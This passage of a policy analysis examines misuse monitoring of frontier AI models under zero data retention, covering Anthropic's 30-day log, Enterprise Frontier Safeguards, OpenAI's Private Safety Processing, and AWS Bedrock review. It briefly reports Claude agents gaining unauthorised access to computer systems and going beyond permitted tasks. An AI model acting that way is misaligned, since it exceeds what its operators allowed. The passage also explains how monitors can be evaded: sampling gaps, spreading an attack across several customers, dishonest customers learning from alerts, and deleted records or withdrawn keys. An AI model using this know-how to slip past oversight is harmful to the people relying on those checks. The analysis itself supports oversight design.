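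Microsoft has offered Azure customers a tool for part of misuse monitoring. The customer attaches an anonymous identifier for each user to its requests. Language models score the traffic as it passes through, and the tool ranks the users who look most abusive. It works only if the customer sends the identifiers, and someone still has to act on the ranking.

Reporting laws don't necessarily require customers to look for misuse. In the United States, a company must report suspected child sexual abuse material, enticement or child sex trafficking if it becomes aware of it, according to the *2025 CyberTipline Report* from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the non-profit that receives these reports. NCMEC's chief executive, DeLaune (2025), told a US Senate subcommittee that the law doesn't require companies to search for such material. A customer that keeps no prompts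 and runs no classifiers may never become aware of anything it has to report.

### Microsoft keeps a log in each region

A provider can offer regional storage and still keep a log for abuse monitoring, as Microsoft does with its Azure service. Microsoft maintains a separate abuse-monitoring store in every geography where it offers the models, and divides each store by customer. A customer in Europe gets local storage and European reviewers as well as ordinary monitoring.

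So storing data in-country doesn't have to end monitoring. OpenAI's API has no content log outside the United States because of the retention terms OpenAI sets for those regions, and a different contract could allow one. But OpenAI gains nothing from Microsoft's approach, since Microsoft doesn't pass prompts to it. Azure's monitoring, as Microsoft described it when introducing the tool for customers, also analyses each customer's resource (its own instance of the service) rather than individual users, so it may not connect the parts of an attack spread over several customers.

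Azure customers can also ask for modified abuse monitoring, separately from choosing a region. Microsoft limits it to customers that are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme, and may apply stricter criteria to some advanced models. If Microsoft agrees, it stops storing prompts for review and its employees stop reading them. The customer can check this by confirming that the "ContentLogging" setting is "false".

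AI models may still review prompts and responses automatically in real time. If they find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access and may ask the customer to accept human review again to avoid further limits. OpenAI's override takes effect after a notice, whereas Microsoft asks for agreement but can slow down or suspend the access of a customer who refuses.

Microsoft also acknowledges that detection may be less accurate under modified monitoring, when no human review takes place, but it doesn't say by how much. Microsoft's reviewers normally confirm or correct the automated system's decisions. Without them, an attacker may pass as a security tester, or a real tester may lose access. A customer that gives up human review for privacy therefore takes on some risk of wrongful suspension.

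### The fall in reports after Meta encrypted Messenger

The AI companies' threat reports don't include detection rates, but encrypted messaging offers a rough comparison. A large company gave up access to the content of messages, and an outside body counted the reports before and after the change.

Meta began turning on end-to-end encryption by default in Facebook Messenger in December 2023 and finished in the summer of 2024. Only the sender and recipient hold the keys to a message encrypted this way, so Meta can't read it. Reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline from all companies and the public fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024.

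More than half of that fall came from a change in counting. In March 2024 Meta began to bundle reports about the same viral image or video. DeLaune unbundled them and counted 29.2 million incidents for 2024, which leaves a fall of about 7 million, or 19%. Facebook alone accounted for roughly 6.9 million, also after adjusting for bundling. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) wrote that bundling "contributed significantly" to the drop. That is true of the headline figure, but bundling doesn't explain the remaining fall of 7 million.

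Meta also stopped reporting a handful of images that year that broke its rules but didn't meet the legal definition of abuse material, which removed up to 200,000 reports. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss, a cloud storage company, reported 20% less than the year before. NCMEC couldn't explain that drop, and Messenger's encryption could hardly have caused it. DeLaune still called encryption the most likely cause of the overall fall. Later NCMEC testimony was a little more cautious, with Coffren (2025) attributing the fall of 7 million to reduced reporting by a handful of platforms and to encryption on several, without ranking the two.

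Meta's own forecasts, made public through a court case in New Mexico, support the case against encryption (Paul and Horwitz, 2026, *Meta executive warned Facebook Messenger encryption plan was 'so irresponsible'*). The Hans India's *Meta Pushed Messenger Encryption Despite Internal Child Safety Warnings, Court Documents Reveal* describes a February 2019 briefing that estimated encryption would have cut the previous year's reports from 18.4 million to 6.4 million. By 2023, according to IBTimes UK, staff were warning that about 7.5 million reports a year could disappear, which came close to what happened. Documents from a lawsuit are a selective record, but forecasts made before the drop are better evidence that encryption caused it than the timing alone.

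A change in European law had a similar effect without any new encryption. From December 2020, EU rules barred platforms from voluntarily scanning for abuse material, until a temporary exemption allowed it again. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* puts the fall in reports for EU jurisdictions during that ban at about 58%. The exemption expired in April 2026, so the ban applies again. This case resembles a data contract more than the Messenger case does, because the platforms often still held the content but weren't allowed to examine it.

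The 19% and 58% figures count reports, and many reports concern the same files, so they don't show that ZDR hides that share of misuse. NCMEC found that 48% of the images and only 28% of the videos companies sent it in 2025 were unique. Losing 7 million reports may mean losing far fewer investigations, though NCMEC is surely right that some of them mattered a great deal.

Encryption also takes away more than ZDR does. Meta can't read encrypted messages, whereas OpenAI's systems read every prompt under ZDR and can refuse to answer it. Much of the reporting from Messenger would have come from recognising known pictures one at a time, which OpenAI can still do with uploaded images. ZDR stops OpenAI from connecting many requests over weeks, and the Messenger figures contain almost no information about that.

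Meta is better placed than a model developer in other respects. The recipient of an encrypted message can report it, and Meta's *Our Approach to Safer Private Messaging* (2021) explains that a report decrypts part of the conversation for the company to examine. When someone asks a model for help with malware, there is no human recipient to report the request. A later victim may see the malware but won't see the prompt. Meta can also observe how people behave towards one another, for example when a teenager blocks an adult. In 2025, it used such metadata and public signals to identify more than 265 million potentially suspicious Facebook accounts, and limited their contact with others. An API account sending text to a model produces fewer signals of this kind.

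Child-safety groups want to restore some detection in end-to-end encrypted messaging by checking files before they are encrypted. *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025), from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, describes how this would work. Software on the sender's phone would compare each file with the IWF's list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images and block any match, without the platform seeing the message. A real-time classifier under zero data retention is similar, since it can block a prohibited AI prompt without the provider keeping a copy.

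## Mandatory retention and customer-held logs

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a developer can assess each request as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier requests. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried two ways to make that comparison possible again. Anthropic first required a 30-day log for its most capable models. Both companies then built systems that keep the log in the customer's storage, where automated monitors, but not the developer's staff, can read it.

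### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applies to "Covered Models", which Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines as models that are a substantial step up from earlier ones and create elevated risk if misused. Anthropic decides which models qualify. By late November its list had six models: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

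The rule affected organisations with ZDR, including those that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Nothing changed for most users, because Anthropic already kept their prompts. On its own platform, Anthropic let organisations with ZDR switch retention on for one workspace (a separately managed part of an account) and keep ZDR in the others. A bank could try Fable 5 in one workspace while its lawyers kept using an older Claude model in another. On Microsoft's cloud, the bank would have needed a separate subscription to do the same.

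By default, Anthropic employees cannot open retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may do so in some cases, such as when an automated system flags the content. Eligible customers can also encrypt the logs with their own keys and receive audit records of access to them.

These limits should keep nearly all of a customer's conversations from being read by people. They are less reassuring for a law firm, whose work on a hacking case could easily trigger a flag and lead to an outsider reading privileged material.

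### The case for a compulsory log

Anthropic mainly argues that some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed alone, and the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025 supports this. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites a newer case that also fits, an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

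Stolen access is a second reason. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse it saw in 2026 involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers. A bank may not know that its API key has leaked. The thief's first request might look like any other, but if a key has been used for months to summarise loan documents and is then used to ask about network scanning, the change would stand out to a monitor that keeps some record of earlier requests.

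The log can also help detect misbehaviour by the model itself. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An agent that works for days may start with a permitted task and go well beyond it, and a monitor that checks one step at a time can't easily detect how far it has gone.

Anthropic has also answered the suspicion that it wanted the data for training, saying it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission.

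### What regulated customers objected to

Anthropic says most of the companies it consulted accepted the security argument but objected to who held the data. A company that lets another supplier store confidential material may have to notify all of its own customers and amend their contracts. Other rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers lack the clearance that a bank's own investigators already have for that work, however carefully Anthropic records what its reviewers open.

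Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, spent months working out the details with Anthropic. They settled who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when, if ever, a person could look at the data.

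OpenAI used the dispute to promote an alternative. On 19 August, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) criticised unnamed developers for requiring retention that conflicted with customers' security obligations and commitments to the people they serve. OpenAI had a commercial interest in making this criticism because it was seeking the same customers, but the criticism matches what those customers told Anthropic.

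It is also unclear how much the rule achieved. Organisations have to qualify for ZDR, and networks of fraudulent accounts like those in the Alibaba case would be very unlikely to, so the rule added monitoring mostly where the account holder was least likely to be the attacker. It could still catch the use of stolen keys, dishonest employees, runaway agents and misuse by users of products built on Claude. These are serious risks, and an unmonitored account is more valuable to a thief. But a customer such as a bank wants to catch most of this too, because it would be among the victims. A customer that shares the developer's interest can reasonably hold the log and investigate the alerts itself.

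### The rule since September

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), its system for customer-held logs. Until EFS was ready, the company offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and the newly released Fable 5.1, and later added Fable 5.2. PYMNTS notes in *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing for an expected stock market listing.

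The temporary offer names only the Fable models. Customers may use it only for their own internal business applications, though some companies that build products on Claude can pass it on to their business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. Real-time classifiers and account enforcement still apply, and Anthropic may change or withdraw the offer, including in response to misuse.

EFS opened as a public beta on 23 November. The 30-day rule remains the default, and the current wording makes 30 days a minimum. In late November, a business customer's position depended on the model and the terms:

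| Model and terms | What happens to prompts and responses | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|
| Older Claude models | The customer's existing terms apply, including ZDR | Depends on those terms |
| Covered Models, standard terms | The provider keeps them for at least 30 days | Software, and approved reviewers in limited cases |
| Fable models, temporary ZDR | The provider keeps no monitoring log | Nobody, once the model has answered |
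| Fable models, EFS beta | The customer stores them | Software, and the customer's own staff |

For almost twelve weeks, Anthropic offered some customers its most capable general-release models without the cross-request detection it had called necessary in June. Limiting the offer to internal applications reduced the risk, since an employer knows its staff, although a stolen key works just as well on an internal application. Anthropic evidently found the remaining risk tolerable for a vetted group and a limited time. This weakens the case for mandatory retention for those customers, but provides little evidence about others.

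### How OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), began reaching API customers in phases on 22 September. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a post by an AI consultancy, summarises the implementation guide that OpenAI wrote for them. Suppose the ministry in Tokyo has ZDR and adopts PSP. A request would then go through these steps:

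1. The model answers, and OpenAI's existing classifiers check the exchange on its own, as they already do under ZDR.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for further analysis, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response.
3. The system writes this record to storage that the ministry controls, on Amazon's S3 or Microsoft's Azure, with a 30-day expiry. The ministry must not set its storage to delete records sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
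4. OpenAI's automated systems examine related records together.
5. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert. The ministry receives the full alert.
6. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The ministry can investigate in its own systems and, if it wants to appeal, choose what to show OpenAI.

The ministry can also add its own encryption key, so that OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record. OpenAI says that in an existing product that encrypts saved content with customer keys, each piece of data has its own key, which OpenAI stores only in encrypted form. To read the data, OpenAI asks the customer's key service to decrypt that key, then uses it to decrypt the content. It holds the decrypted key in memory and never writes it to storage. The customer can refuse future requests, but OpenAI's software has access to the text each time the customer's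 service approves one.

OpenAI's general policy lets a customer appeal a penalty by emailing the safety team or contacting support. OpenAI may reassess the decision in light of new information, and it reverses the penalty if the appeal succeeds. Under PSP, most of the new information would have to come from the customer, because OpenAI's staff can't open even the flagged exchange.

In August, OpenAI also described a version in which it stores the logs on its own machines and the customer controls the encryption keys. Its current terms for Private Retention, under which OpenAI holds the encrypted logs, allow human review if the law requires it. That exception would serve no purpose unless OpenAI had some way to decrypt the logs.

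The second step matters most for detection, because PSP doesn't record everything. Suppose an attacker sends thirty requests, each so ordinary that no classifier refers it, and the sampling policy selects one exchange in twenty. On average, the store would hold one or two of the thirty. There is a 21% chance that it would hold none and only a 45% chance that it would hold at least two, the fewest that a monitor could compare. Because each request is such weak evidence, even ten linked requests may not be enough to detect the attack.

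OpenAI can reduce this problem by making the referring classifier far more sensitive than the one that blocks requests. If the referring classifier flagged half of the attacker's messages, the monitor would have about fifteen to analyze. The higher sensitivity would also put many more innocent conversations into the customer's storage. How much cross-interaction detection PSP restores therefore depends heavily on the referring classifier's threshold and the sampling rate.

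### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's system appears to keep a fuller record. Customers store the inputs and outputs in their own cloud accounts, and automated systems analyse "a rolling window of traffic" for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partner keeps a copy once the data reaches the customer's storage, according to Pogorelec.

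When the monitor finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer can collect the alert from storage or through an API and feed it into the software its security team already uses for other alerts. The team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*).

Wells Fargo describes the arrangement in a statement on Anthropic's page: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, however, the cloud company operates the detection.

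Anthropic describes customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that the customer's cloud provider logs every operation Anthropic performs with the key. The customer's security team could notice if Anthropic began decrypting ten times as many records as usual, though the log wouldn't show what Anthropic's software did with them.

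Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage, each read and write, and moving data out. They also have to staff the alert queue.

The beta runs on Anthropic's own platform, on the version of that platform hosted on Amazon's cloud, on Amazon Bedrock and on Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. In September, Anthropic promised EFS for Claude Enterprise and Claude Code, but Pogorelec doesn't list either among the beta's platforms. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts on "their own servers", but for now those servers have to be rented from Amazon or Google.

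| | OpenAI's PSP with ZDR | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| What enters the log | Exchanges that a classifier refers, plus a sample | Prompts and responses, apparently without prior selection |
| Storage | The customer's Amazon or Microsoft account | The customer's Amazon or Google account |
| How long records last | 30 days | A rolling window |
| Who runs the analysis | OpenAI | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on their own services |
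| What reaches the developer | An alert's category and severity | The customer's report after its review |
| Who reads flagged content | The customer | The customer |

The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies. If so, a customer could choose a very short retention period, which would leave the monitor little data to compare unless Anthropic sets a minimum.

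Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches have converged since August. That month, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thought Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade press report. Under EFS, Anthropic's customers now hold the case too. EFS may go further than PSP, because Anthropic says the flags go directly to the customer and its announcement mentions no automatic copy for Anthropic.

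### Checking that only software reads the log

Both companies promise that people won't read the content, but their monitoring software has to decrypt the records, wherever the customer stores them, to detect a hacking campaign. The decrypted text is briefly readable in a computer's memory, so the customer has to trust that the computer is running the promised monitor and that no administrator can read that memory.

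Gogia considered the design feasible but thought the hard part was giving customers a way to verify it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* made a similar point in August, before OpenAI had published technical details.

Confidential computing is one way to provide that proof. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the operating system can't read. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* adds that a TEE disables debugging tools, which an administrator could otherwise use to watch or change the program. The TEE can also produce a signed statement of which code it is running. Checking that statement from another machine is called remote attestation.

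Applied to a customer-held log, the process could work like this:

1. The monitoring program starts inside a TEE, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of its code.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for.
3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs.
4. If they match, the service releases the decryption key to that TEE and to nothing else.
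5. The program reads the records and sends out only an alert.

If someone at the developer changed the program to copy prompts, the fingerprint would change and the customer's service would withhold the key. With an ordinary customer-managed key, the service can identify who is requesting decryption but not what their software will do with the decrypted data.

Attestation shows which program is running, but someone still has to establish that the program is harmless. Customers could inspect the code, but the developer has good reason to hide its classifiers from anyone who might want to evade them. An independent auditor could inspect the program instead and publish the fingerprint of the approved version. The auditor would have to repeat this whenever the developer updated the monitor, perhaps in a hurry after a new attack.

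Tetali of OpenAI argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk given for the company, that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can improve both safety and privacy. Tetali disputes the assumption that safety requires broad visibility into user data.

*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that attests both the main processor and the GPU, using Intel and NVIDIA hardware that is already on sale. The researchers tested it with Llama-3 8B, which is small by current standards, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work for a frontier model spread over many GPUs. A safety classifier may be an easier place to start because it can be much smaller than the model it monitors.

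OpenAI's August announcement and Anthropic's September announcement mention neither TEEs nor attestation. They describe encryption, customer keys and limits on staff access, and Anthropic's also mentions audit logs. These measures make it harder to read customer data secretly and in some cases leave traces, but they don't let a customer prove that no one has done so.

Still, customers with ordinary zero data retention already trust the developer to discard their prompts, which the model has to process unencrypted. A customer-held log increases their exposure, because the prompts are read again over the following weeks, but it relies on the same kind of trust.

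### When the customer is the attacker

Suppose a small software company qualifies for ZDR and then uses the model to break into its competitors' systems. Through PSP, OpenAI would still learn that the account had triggered, say, a severe cyber alert. OpenAI could suspend the account without reading anything, or notify the company before using Safety Retention to read flagged content from then on. But the company itself would have received the full alert, and could use it to learn which behaviour to avoid.

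EFS seems weaker here. The alert goes to the company's own security team, which in this example works for the attacker and can report it as a false alarm. Real-time classifiers could still block the worst requests, and Anthropic can see account data. But unless Anthropic also automatically receives a copy of each Safety Case, the cross-request monitoring adds little protection against a dishonest customer.

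Much therefore depends on how customers are vetted. A large bank under constant supervision is unlikely to run an espionage campaign, and customers like that helped design EFS. The risk would grow if Anthropic extended eligibility to thousands of smaller firms. State agencies pose a different problem, because what a developer considers misuse may be their official work.

### An attack spread over several customers

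An attacker who has stolen keys from three companies can send ten requests through each. Every company's log then holds only a third of the evidence, which in the earlier probability example was far too little to justify reviewing any of the logs.

Both companies cite coordination across accounts as a reason for their systems. When the accounts belong to one customer, such as a bank with thousands of employees, a monitor reading that customer's log can compare them all. To compare the bank's records with a hospital's, the developer's software would have to combine material from both customers' storage or keep something derived from each. Brown and colleagues' monitor for distributed attacks grouped similar requests from any account, using numerical summaries of their text. Neither company says in its announcement that its system does this across customers, and institutions that asked for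 separate storage might well refuse to allow it.

OpenAI could compare alerts instead. If three unrelated customers triggered mild cyber alerts on the same afternoon while connecting from the same unusual network, an investigator would have a lead. This works only if each third of the attack is suspicious enough to trigger an alert on its own. Anthropic has even less to compare if it depends on customers' reports, which may arrive days apart.

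A compulsory log held by the developer is clearly better on this point because one monitor can search many customers' traffic, at least when they buy directly from the developer. When they buy through Amazon Bedrock or Google, the cloud company keeps the retained data.

### Missing keys and deleted records

A customer can make evidence unavailable by deleting the records or failing to supply the key needed to read them. The reason may be innocent. For example, an administrator might delete old files to save money, or replace an encryption key without telling the team that runs the AI service.

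OpenAI's index should make a missing record noticeable, since an entry would point to something that's no longer there, but it can't restore the record. OpenAI prohibits customers from deleting records early and has reserved the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models. A customer that kept losing its logs could presumably lose ZDR too, though that wouldn't affect an attacker who had already finished.

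Cloud storage can prevent early deletion by locking files for a fixed period, even against the account's owner. A 30-day lock would fit PSP's rule. But the lock doesn't protect the encryption key, and without the key the file is useless to an investigator. Developers could refuse to serve the model whenever a test record can't be written and read back. That would solve most of the problem, but a mistake in a hospital's key settings would shut down its AI tools.

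A log held by the developer can have the same weakness. Anthropic lets eligible customers encrypt the 30-day log with their own keys too, and those who do could presumably make it unreadable by withdrawing the key.

### False alarms

Under both designs, the person who can check whether an alert is false works for the customer. OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity. If a bank replies that the "attacker" was its own security tester, OpenAI must believe the bank, ask it to share the conversation, or suspend the account anyway. The bank may be unable to share the conversation if it contains a client's secrets. Honest customers with strict confidentiality duties could therefore find it hardest to show that an alert was false.

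The customer also needs enough context to judge the alert. EFS keeps the transcripts in the customer's storage, but under PSP the store may hold only selected exchanges. A customer that keeps no other logs might then find the flagged message without the conversation around it.

The workload could be large. At the 1.5% false-alarm rate that Brown and colleagues measured in one test, a bank whose staff hold 20,000 conversations a day would receive about 300 false alerts a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI surely set stricter thresholds, but a stricter threshold misses more attacks. Gogia told CBINEWS that ZDR moves the burden of forensic work but does not remove it.

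Developers also lose a way to improve their classifiers, because reviewers who can read flagged text can learn why a classifier was wrong and fix it. Under EFS, according to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't train its classifiers on the content. It can still learn from the verdicts that customers send back, but "this was a false alarm" is much less helpful than the conversation itself. Attacks that the monitor misses are even harder to learn from, because no alert prompts the customer to look.

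### Would a strict residency law allow it?

Customer-held logs can easily satisfy a law that only requires stored content to stay in the country. The Tokyo ministry could set up its storage in a Japanese data centre, which would meet the requirement more directly than relying on OpenAI's storage there. PSP works with ZDR, and OpenAI accepts ZDR customers in its Japanese region, so the ministry could probably use both.

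A law that also requires processing in the country is harder to satisfy, because the monitor may run in a different place from the model and the log. Under its residency terms, OpenAI doesn't commit to in-region processing in Japan. In the regions where it does, the commitment covers inference and doesn't separately cover where PSP analyses the records, so a European customer would want a written commitment on the location of that analysis.

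For EFS, the answer depends on who operates the service. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, all the data stays within the cloud company's environment, but that environment spans many countries, so a customer would need a further promise about the region. On Anthropic's own platform, customers can choose to run the model in the United States or anywhere. Anthropic also warns customers that they may have to pay egress fees, which cloud companies charge when data leaves their network or a region. This suggests that, for some customers, the monitor runs outside the network or region where the log is stored.

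Under PSP, the safety signal probably crosses the border. OpenAI lets metadata and usage data leave the region if they contain no customer content, and an alert with a category and a severity seems to qualify. With ten categories and five levels of severity, there would be only 50 possible alerts, which is less than six bits of information. But the signal also has to identify an account, and if that account belongs to one official, the alert would indicate that this person may have attempted a cyberattack. A privacy regulator could reasonably treat that as personal data, even without the prompt. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether vendors retain metadata, telemetry and safety signals as well as prompts.

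Under EFS, the Safety Case can stay in the customer's storage, and the customer decides what to report to Anthropic. This makes EFS easier to reconcile with a law against exporting even derived data, but also weaker against a dishonest customer.

Neither system would satisfy a government that wants its data beyond the reach of American law. OpenAI would have only alerts and an index to hand over, which is an improvement on a 30-day log of prompts. But the records are stored with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which all fall under the CLOUD Act. Encrypting the records helps only if the key is also beyond the reach of American law. OpenAI's existing product for customer-managed keys works directly with the key services of the same three companies, and customers who use another service must copy their keys into one of them. A Japanese ministry could therefore keep its log in Japan, encrypted with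 its own key, and still depend on an American company to protect both the log and the key.

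## When the cloud operator does the monitoring

Amazon Bedrock lets customers use AI models from many developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, in the data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Customers send their prompts to AWS. Under the rules in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores and processes any content it retains for misuse monitoring and doesn't share it with the developers. So AWS, rather than Anthropic, has to notice if someone uses Claude on Bedrock to plan a break-in over several weeks.

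### What AWS keeps and who reads it

The amount of monitoring depends on the model:

| Model on Bedrock | What AWS retains to find misuse | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | By AWS staff |
| OpenAI's proprietary models, such as GPT-6 Astra | Traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | None mentioned |
| OpenAI's open-weight models | Exempt from the rule for OpenAI's other models | None mentioned |
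| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | None |

For every model, AWS may also store and review images that appear to show child sexual abuse, and may report them.

OpenAI's proprietary models get less monitoring on Bedrock than on OpenAI's own API, which logs all traffic by default. An attack using only ordinary-looking requests would not appear in Bedrock's log.

Customers consent through a setting. AWS's *Data retention* ranks the setting's levels from strictest to most permissive: no retention, the model's default, review by AWS, and sharing with the developer. If the customer's setting is stricter than a model allows, Bedrock rejects the request. Permission beyond what a model requires has no effect, so a ministry could allow review for Fable and AWS would still keep none of its Opus 4.8 prompts. An administrator can also forbid human review across an organisation, which makes the Fable models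 unavailable there.

AWS's abuse-detection rules mention human review only for flagged traffic, but its retention rules allow staff to review any Fable request. Reviewing only flagged traffic is probably the usual practice, but a law firm would be wise to plan for the possibility that staff will review any of its requests.

AWS reviews content only when a model's developer makes this a condition of supplying the model. AWS also consults the developer before granting zero data retention (ZDR) on a model that normally requires a log. For example, customers eligible for Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR for internal work until 31 December 2026. Anthropic therefore has considerable influence over how closely AWS monitors Claude, even though it doesn't receive the content AWS reviews.

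If AWS finds a possible violation, it may email the address on the customer's account to ask for an explanation. It can suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer has broken the terms or doesn't reply. An honest customer could lose access because the address on its account belongs to a former employee.

### How review moved from Anthropic to AWS

In June 2026, Bedrock's rule for the same models was nearly the opposite. When AWS announced Fable 5 on 9 June, it told customers that once they opted in, their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Anthropic required human review and 30 days of retention. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, model developers had never seen customers' content from any earlier model on Bedrock.

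Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected in Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* that customers valued Bedrock as a neutral intermediary between themselves and the developers. InfoQ reported that European customers would have to add Anthropic to their records of who processes their data and amend their contracts, and that hospitals with an AWS agreement on health data might need another with Anthropic. AWS also released the sharing option at the same time as the models, without advance notice, and recorded changes to it under a new heading in its activity logs, so a security team's existing alarms could miss an employee switching it on.

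Dated versions of the companies' documents show roughly when the rule changed:

| Date in 2026 | Published by | Rule for Fable on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | AWS | AWS shares prompts and responses with Anthropic |
| 16 June | AWS | The same |
| 26 July | Anthropic | Retained data stays in AWS |
| 1 September | AWS | AWS staff review content, with no sharing required |
| 23 November | AWS | The same, and the old sharing option is "legacy" |

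So the change came between 16 June and 26 July. The US export-control order kept the models offline from 12 June to 1 July. AWS may have changed the rule when it restored them, but these dates aren't enough to confirm that. During the three days in June when the models were available, the terms allowed AWS to pass everything to Anthropic.

AWS doesn't explain the change in its documents. The complaints are a plausible reason, since the new rule resolves the main complaint. But the rule also prevents Anthropic from using the log to look for patterns across many exchanges, as it wanted to. Only AWS can now do that for Bedrock traffic.

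The sharing option still exists, although AWS says it doesn't share content with developers "today". Customers who chose it in June can keep using Fable without changing anything, because permission to share also counts as permission for AWS to review. AWS still recommends switching to the review setting, which seems sensible because customers who stay on the old setting have already agreed to sharing if AWS ever resumes it.

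### The European Sovereign Cloud

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud is a separate cloud for customers who want European control over their data and the cloud's operation. Fröhlich and Söldner report in *AWS Sovereign Cloud* that it opened in January 2026 with a company structure under German law and operating staff based only in the EU. Its first region is in Brandenburg, and AWS plans to invest €7.8 billion in it by 2040.

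AWS also publishes Bedrock's abuse-detection rules, including those for Fable, on the sovereign cloud's documentation site. The only differences AWS lists between Bedrock there and elsewhere are in the choice of models and features. A reader could easily conclude that the sovereign cloud offers Fable and that AWS monitors its use there.

But the region list in AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, as it stood on 11 November, doesn't include the sovereign region. The site also carries AWS's *Models at a glance*, which names GPT-6 and many Claude models, but this is the catalogue for Bedrock as a whole. Buyers have to check each model's own region list:

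| Model | Listed for the sovereign region in November 2026? |
|---|---|
| Nova Lite, a low-cost Amazon model from 2024 | Yes |
| Nova 2 Lite, its 2025 successor | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No |

In May, Amazon announced Nova 2 Lite for the sovereign cloud "in the coming months", along with open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI. AWS's *Nova 2 Lite* page still didn't list the region on 7 November.

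AWS's *Nova Lite* confirms that the older model runs inside the sovereign region. Amazon is both developer and operator, so the monitoring hasn't moved to another company. The OpenAI models that AWS has promised would be a better example of that move. But AWS's rules exempt OpenAI's open-weight models from the 30-day log of flagged traffic, so AWS would have little stored evidence to examine if they arrived.

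European customers can use Fable 5.1 through AWS's ordinary regions, but only with global routing, which may send a request to any part of the world. AWS recommends this option for customers with no residency constraints. AWS stores the retained text wherever it processed the request, so a prompt sent through Frankfurt could be stored in a monitoring log in Ohio. The ministry in Tokyo would face the same problem, because AWS's Tokyo region also offers the model only through global routing. American government customers have a better option, since AWS (2026) offers the model in GovCloud, its cloud for the US government, where one region can both receive and process requests.

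In the sovereign cloud, a privacy promise can also conflict with human review. Fröhlich and Söldner report that AWS promises "Zero Operator Access" for the software that runs models on Bedrock, so operating staff can never view prompts or responses. AWS's abuse-detection rules make exceptions to this promise for misuse monitoring. If Fable came to the sovereign region on its current terms, somebody at AWS would have to be able to read flagged prompts. To keep that access in Europe, AWS would need reviewers there who know enough about cyberattacks and biology to judge the prompts.

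### Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's 30-day rule applies on all three large clouds, but the company that holds the log can differ. Anthropic says that on Google Cloud, the retained data stays with Google. For Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for AI models, Anthropic explains how to switch retention on but doesn't say who holds the data. Microsoft keeps the log for OpenAI's models, but the same may not be true of Claude, which comes from a different developer under different terms.

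AWS also sells Claude through two services that are easy to confuse. AWS holds the log on Bedrock, while Anthropic handles it on Claude Platform on AWS, under the same controls as on its own API.

In the table below, "unspecified" means that Anthropic's article on the rule doesn't cover the point.

| Service | Who stores the log | Who may read it | Who can suspend the customer | What reaches the developer |
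|---|---|---|---|---|
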